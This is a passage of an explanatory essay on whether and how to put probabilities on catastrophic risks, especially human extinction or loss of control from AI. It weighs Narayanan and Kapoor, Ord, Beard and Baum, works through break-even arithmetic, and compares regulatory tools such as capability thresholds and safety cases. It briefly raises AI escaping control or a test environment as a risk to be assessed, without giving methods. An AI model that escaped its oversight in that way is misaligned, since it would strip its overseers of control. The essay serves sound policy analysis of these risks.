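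A single rate for all 135 flights is questionable because NASA kept changing the Shuttle. In a retrospective analysis near the end of the programme, NASA engineers estimated that each early flight had about a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster, and each of the last flights about 1 in 90. If the risk was 1 in 10 on each of the first 24 flights, the chance of completing them all without a loss was only 8%. Managers had treated those successes as evidence of safety, but these may have been mostly luck.

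Engineers can also be far too pessimistic. In the 1960s, a calculation for NASA reportedly put the chance of landing people on the Moon and returning them safely below 5%. Six of the seven missions that set out to land succeeded, and the crew of the seventh returned alive. So the Shuttle's record isn't a reason to always believe the highest estimate.

There is reason to distrust a very low estimate from an organisation that wants to go ahead, particularly if its own technical staff give much higher figures. This applies to AI companies as well as space agencies. The safety officer's method is harder to apply to AI, because he could count thousands of launches of similar rockets and there is no comparable record of AI systems more capable than people.

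## The dispute over whether to put numbers on these risks

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They make their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about the use of these probability estimates in public policy. They don't object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability, and they are content for researchers and companies to use such forecasts. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess isn't one, even when it is expressed as a percentage. For example, if a government cites a 10% risk of catastrophe to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, the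 people who lose out can reasonably ask where that figure came from.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can answer that question only with past cases, a theory or her own judgement.

Car insurers estimate risk from past cases. They have to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest this choice might change an estimate by only about 20%. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate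 would apply only to today's technology.

Forecasters can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Forecasters have no similar theory for AI. Some have assumed that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that is right, the assumption has no bearing on whether people would keep control of the system.

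The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone could produce. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

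They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't make these forecasts reliable, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every event's true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, and all probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better.

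Most of that trillion comes from the example's setup, in which only one question in 100 has a true probability below 1% and the two forecasters agree on all the others. If both answered the same independent questions, all about events with probabilities below 1%, roughly 800 questions would be enough. An organiser might collect that many about power cuts or cyber attacks. Nobody has 800 resolved questions about AI disasters, so the objection still holds for AI, but because of a shortage of suitable questions, not a flaw in scoring.

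Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high P(doom) can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but leave them aside, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

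One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about inflated estimates is weaker. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.505%. They suggest that her real belief may be closer to her median. But a planner needs the mean, because expected loss depends on it.

The same issue affects whole models. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. He argues that means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and stresses that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Even if so, this is little help to a planner, because the less likely, higher values can account for most of the expected loss, as with the solar storm estimates.

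### What numbers make visible

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. They would rather drop the "charade of quantification" and have people state their fears in words.

But the story also supports using numbers. If Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how much danger she still saw. Because she gave a number, Narayanan and Kapoor could comment that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit at roughly 0.015%.

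Forecasters who replied to the essay argued that numbers also help people discuss how they would respond to new evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of human extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyber attack will shut down the American grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent. They imply a probability of 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, that the attack happens and extinction follows, which is ten times her total estimate for extinction from AI. If she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "I'd be more worried", neither she nor anyone else could have caught the mistake.

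Supporters of numerical estimates also argue that a number can track a changing situation. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when commentators still disagreed, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was useful, but an invasion has precedents and visible preparations, and the outcome was known within weeks. An estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI can change just as often without becoming more accurate.

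The philosopher Toby Ord defends publishing rough numbers even for extinction. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* describes the one in six as the chance of humanity's future "being extinguished this century". The figure includes disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from.

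Ord bases his one-in-ten estimate for AI on the view of AI researchers, who on the whole see about an even chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within a century. His estimate then implies a chance of roughly 20% that such an AI leads to an existential catastrophe. He asks readers to treat his numbers as orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, so his range for AI is about 3–30%. He writes that he prefers to commit to numbers because others can then correct him.

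Stating the steps makes the estimate easier to criticise. Someone can accept the even chance and reject the 20%, which has much less evidence behind it. The factor of three is also a judgement and may be too narrow. The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, far below Ord's range, though it covers fewer outcomes.

Ord also argues that someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% is closer to his view than it seems, because both estimates make AI a global priority. Whether people whose estimates differ tenfold can agree on a particular action depends on its cost and effectiveness.

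### A £200 million decision

Suppose a government can spend £200 million on equipment that would halve the chance of a £50 billion loss, such as a long national power outage. Let c be the cost of the measure, L the loss, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. The measure pays for itself if the probability of the loss is above

p = c / (r × L)

which here is £200 million / (0.5 × £50 billion), or 0.8%.

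| Chance of the loss | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £2.5 million | −£197.5 million |
| 0.8% | £200 million | £0 |
| 1% | £250 million | £50 million |
| 20% | £5 billion | £4.8 billion |

Two advisers who put the chance at 1% and 20% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should recommend the equipment. If their estimates are 0.01% and 1%, the recommendation depends on which estimate is right.

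The same reasoning shows how much further research is worth. If a minister thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the right probability, her overall estimate is 0.505%, and she shouldn't buy. If she could find out which was right, she would buy in the 1% case and gain £50 million, so the answer is worth up to £25 million. Finding out whether the probability is 1% or 20% would be worth nothing for this decision, because she would buy either way.

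A minister who refuses the equipment is acting as if the chance were below 0.8%, even if she has never estimated it. But she may have other reasons to refuse, such as a better use for the money. If she could spend it on something that saves £3 for every £1, the equipment would have to match that return, which requires a probability of 2.4%. The advisers who estimate 1% and 20% would then disagree about whether to buy it.

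How much the measure reduces the risk matters as much as the probability of the loss. If the equipment removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 4%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that policy depends on how much a measure would change the risk, which P(doom) doesn't show.

For extinction, the break-even probability can be very low. If 8 billion lives count as £2 million each, a £200 million measure that halved the risk would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 40 million, which is lower than nearly every published estimate. The probability is then hardly worth debating, and it is harder to judge whether such a cheap measure could halve the risk. For a measure that also halved the risk but cost the world £10 trillion, such as a long halt to AI development, the break-even probability would be 0.125%. People who put the risk at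 0.01% and 10% would then disagree about whether the measure was worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about expensive restrictions of this kind.

They also point out that if extinction counts as an infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, the break-even probability is zero, and any chance of reducing the risk justifies any cost. The calculation then no longer helps anyone choose, because both supporters and opponents of a restriction can claim some chance that their policy prevents extinction.

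### When a decision needs a number

Researchers on existential risk have had a similar argument about method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and practical value, and every method did badly on at least one of these. All the sources on AI relied at least partly on opinion. The largest disagreement they found was over the risk of a pandemic from experiments that alter influenza viruses. Researchers used the same simple model and got estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

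Beard and his colleagues nevertheless consider numbers necessary, because governments have to choose which risks to reduce first, and some technologies lower one risk while raising another.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is less convinced. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, separates two probabilities that a single figure hides:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(initial event) × P(harm reaches the threshold, given the event)

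If a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and would cause civilisation to collapse in 5% of cases, the chance of a collapse caused by nuclear war is 0.5%. Engineers and historians can help estimate the first probability, but the second depends on how well the survivors cope, which is a different subject.

Baum also found that the easier methods Beard and his colleagues list tend to produce worse results, so a quick estimate may be worse than none. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he argues that a number matters only when a decision depends on it. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Officials often learn more from the reasoning in a risk analysis than from its final figure.

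In their response, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that better methods generally take more work, but they think researchers could easily improve. For example, they write in their original article that researchers could record their reasoning and uncertainty. This takes almost no effort, but many avoid it because they fear looking less credible.

The break-even calculation resolves much of this disagreement. Almost every real measure has some cost, so few decisions meet Baum's condition exactly, but a cheap measure with a large effect comes close. A rough estimate is enough if all the plausible probabilities fall on the same side of the break-even point. Beard and his colleagues are right about the remaining cases, especially when many measures compete for one budget.

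### Ranges and rules without probabilities

Forecasters can avoid false precision by stating a range, or a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Beard and colleagues recommend the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for how likely an outcome is and another for how confident its authors are. An outcome can then be rated "likely" with low confidence. A minister can learn from such a rating that the estimate may change, but not what to do in the meantime.

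The equipment is worth buying if the chance of the £50 billion loss is above the break-even point of 0.8%. She should therefore buy it if the estimated range is 1–20%, but not if it is 0.01–0.5%. A range of 0.1–5% includes the break-even point, so she can't decide from the range alone. A range that reflects the real uncertainty about a rare disaster is often wider still. Beard and his colleagues quote Love's comment that the chance of another Carrington storm is "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

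The minister could avoid needing a single probability by always acting on the worst figure in the range. She would then buy, because 5% is above 0.8%. But only the top of the range would matter, so anyone who could get a higher figure included could decide the outcome.

She could instead minimise regret, which is the difference between the result of her choice and the best result she could have had. If she doesn't buy and the chance is 5%, she forgoes a net gain of £1.05 billion. If she buys and the chance is 0.1%, she wastes £175 million. The larger regret comes from not buying, so she buys. In a decision like this one, though, minimising regret always leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, here 2.55%, as the probability, so she is still acting on a probability without stating it.

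A rule that uses no probabilities can do much worse. Suppose she picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without the equipment, the worst outcome is a loss of £50 billion. With it, the disaster could still happen, and she would lose £50.2 billion. Under this rule, she would never buy a safeguard that might fail.

Writers on deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on a model or its probabilities, have a better alternative called robust decision making. Planners start with several possible plans and calculate how each would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They find the futures in which a plan fails, change the plan and test it again. For a power grid, equipment for restarting generators would help after a solar storm, a cyber attack or an operator's mistake, while software that blocks one kind of cyber attack would help only against that attack. The planners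 can prefer the restart equipment without knowing which disaster is most likely.

The plan usually still fails in some futures, and the planners have to decide whether these are probable enough to justify spending more. They only have to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which is easier than estimating it precisely. The Royal Academy of Engineering has advised that the UK register focus more on impact, which also suits cases where officials know much more about the harm than about its likelihood.

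Narayanan and Kapoor favour something similar for AI. They want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". In a comment on the essay in their newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should work in that case too. He also asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk when they consider it so hard to estimate.

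Englander's objection is strong. If a policy has to be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible, the £200 million equipment fails automatically, because it would save almost nothing in that case. Requiring this of every policy means always acting on the lowest estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor can defend the requirement on the grounds that the state must not restrict people's freedom without good evidence, but the requirement doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates.

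Grey and Segerie describe an opposing argument, that prevention deserves priority because humanity couldn't learn from an existential catastrophe and try again. This is a good reason to keep options open while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on prevention. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse once companies and governments have adapted to them.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

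A published estimate can change the risk it describes. Beard and his colleagues note that if people take a threat more seriously, they may do more to prevent it.

In the power outage example, suppose the chance of the loss is 1% without the equipment and 0.5% with it, and the government buys the equipment whenever the official estimate is above 0.8%. Then any estimate the forecasters publish will be wrong. If they publish 1%, the government buys the equipment and the true chance falls to 0.5%. If they publish 0.5%, the government doesn't buy it and the true chance stays at 1%.

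Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing two probabilities, one with the measure and one without, as the Delphi panel did for new safeguards.

Comparing the risk with and without safeguards works best when it is clear what "without" means. The reader who asked how policies change the risk compared AI with asteroids. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on people, so astronomers can calculate the danger as if nobody intervened. But AI exists only because people develop it, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. An AI industry that made no safety improvements would be very strange, so two experts who imagine "no new safeguards" may be estimating the risk for different scenarios.

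### How institutions decide

Some regulators compare a calculated probability with a limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested since 2001 that an accident killing at least 50 people at an industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Engineers can apply such a limit to a chemical plant because they know its parts and have records of how often those parts fail.

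Touzet and colleagues compared five safety-critical industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. One such requirement, cited by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, is that no single failure may cause loss of life. A designer can check this without knowing how often any part fails. The requirement is much harder to guarantee for a modern AI model, which engineers can't split into separate parts.

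AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, and strengthen their safeguards if it can. OpenAI, for example, raised its models' risk rating for such weapons to "high". A company can do this without estimating the chance of an attack, which is faster because a test takes days and gathering the evidence for a probability might take years. But Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. The probability of harm also depends on who wants to attack, which targets they choose and how well those targets are protected. Whoever sets the threshold also needs at least a rough idea of how dangerous a model at that level would be.

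A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, and a regulator or auditor can check it for gaps. It suits a narrow claim, such as that a model can't escape a particular test environment. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk modelling, because the developers who write them don't try to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely and severe each one is. Judging whether a system is "safe enough" also requires a standard for acceptable risk.

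Under one proposed system for AI, developers would have to model the main scenarios, independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies that sign it to model systemic risks. But the cyber models in an earlier section gave results that differed more than tenfold depending on whether people or simulated experts supplied the estimates. A limit is hard to enforce when a company can fall above or below it depending on the method used.

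The British government publishes percentages for floods and power failures but none for a loss of control over AI. In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the minister described the work of the government's AI Security Institute, which studies these risks and aims to make their evaluation more rigorous. The minister gave no probability and did not say whether the modelling was adequate.

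### From 10% to "intolerable"

The Delphi panel gave 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds safeguards. That may seem intolerable by industrial standards, because a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 100 times the limit of one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people.

The comparison holds despite some obvious objections. The panel's catastrophes include financial losses in which nobody dies, but if only one in 50 of the catastrophes killed at least 50 people, the risk would still be twice the limit. The panel could also be wrong. A regulator who gives its figure a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise assumes no risk, would get 1% in five years, or about 0.2% a year. That is ten times the limit for catastrophes that kill at least 50 people.

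The main difficulty is that the limit applies to a single site, whereas the panel considered all AI systems in the world together. The fair comparison is with a limit for a whole technology. In most years, an aviation accident somewhere in the world kills at least 50 people. That is thousands of times more often than the limit allows, yet no government concludes that flying is intolerable. A limit for disasters that kill a million people would need to be far stricter than one for disasters that kill 50, but no regulator has set such a limit for AI as a whole.

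The choice of that limit depends on what people gain from AI, who bears the danger and what the alternatives are, so even accurate probabilities couldn't settle it. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks. If governments wait for the estimates before setting a limit, each side can propose one that gives the verdict it already wanted.
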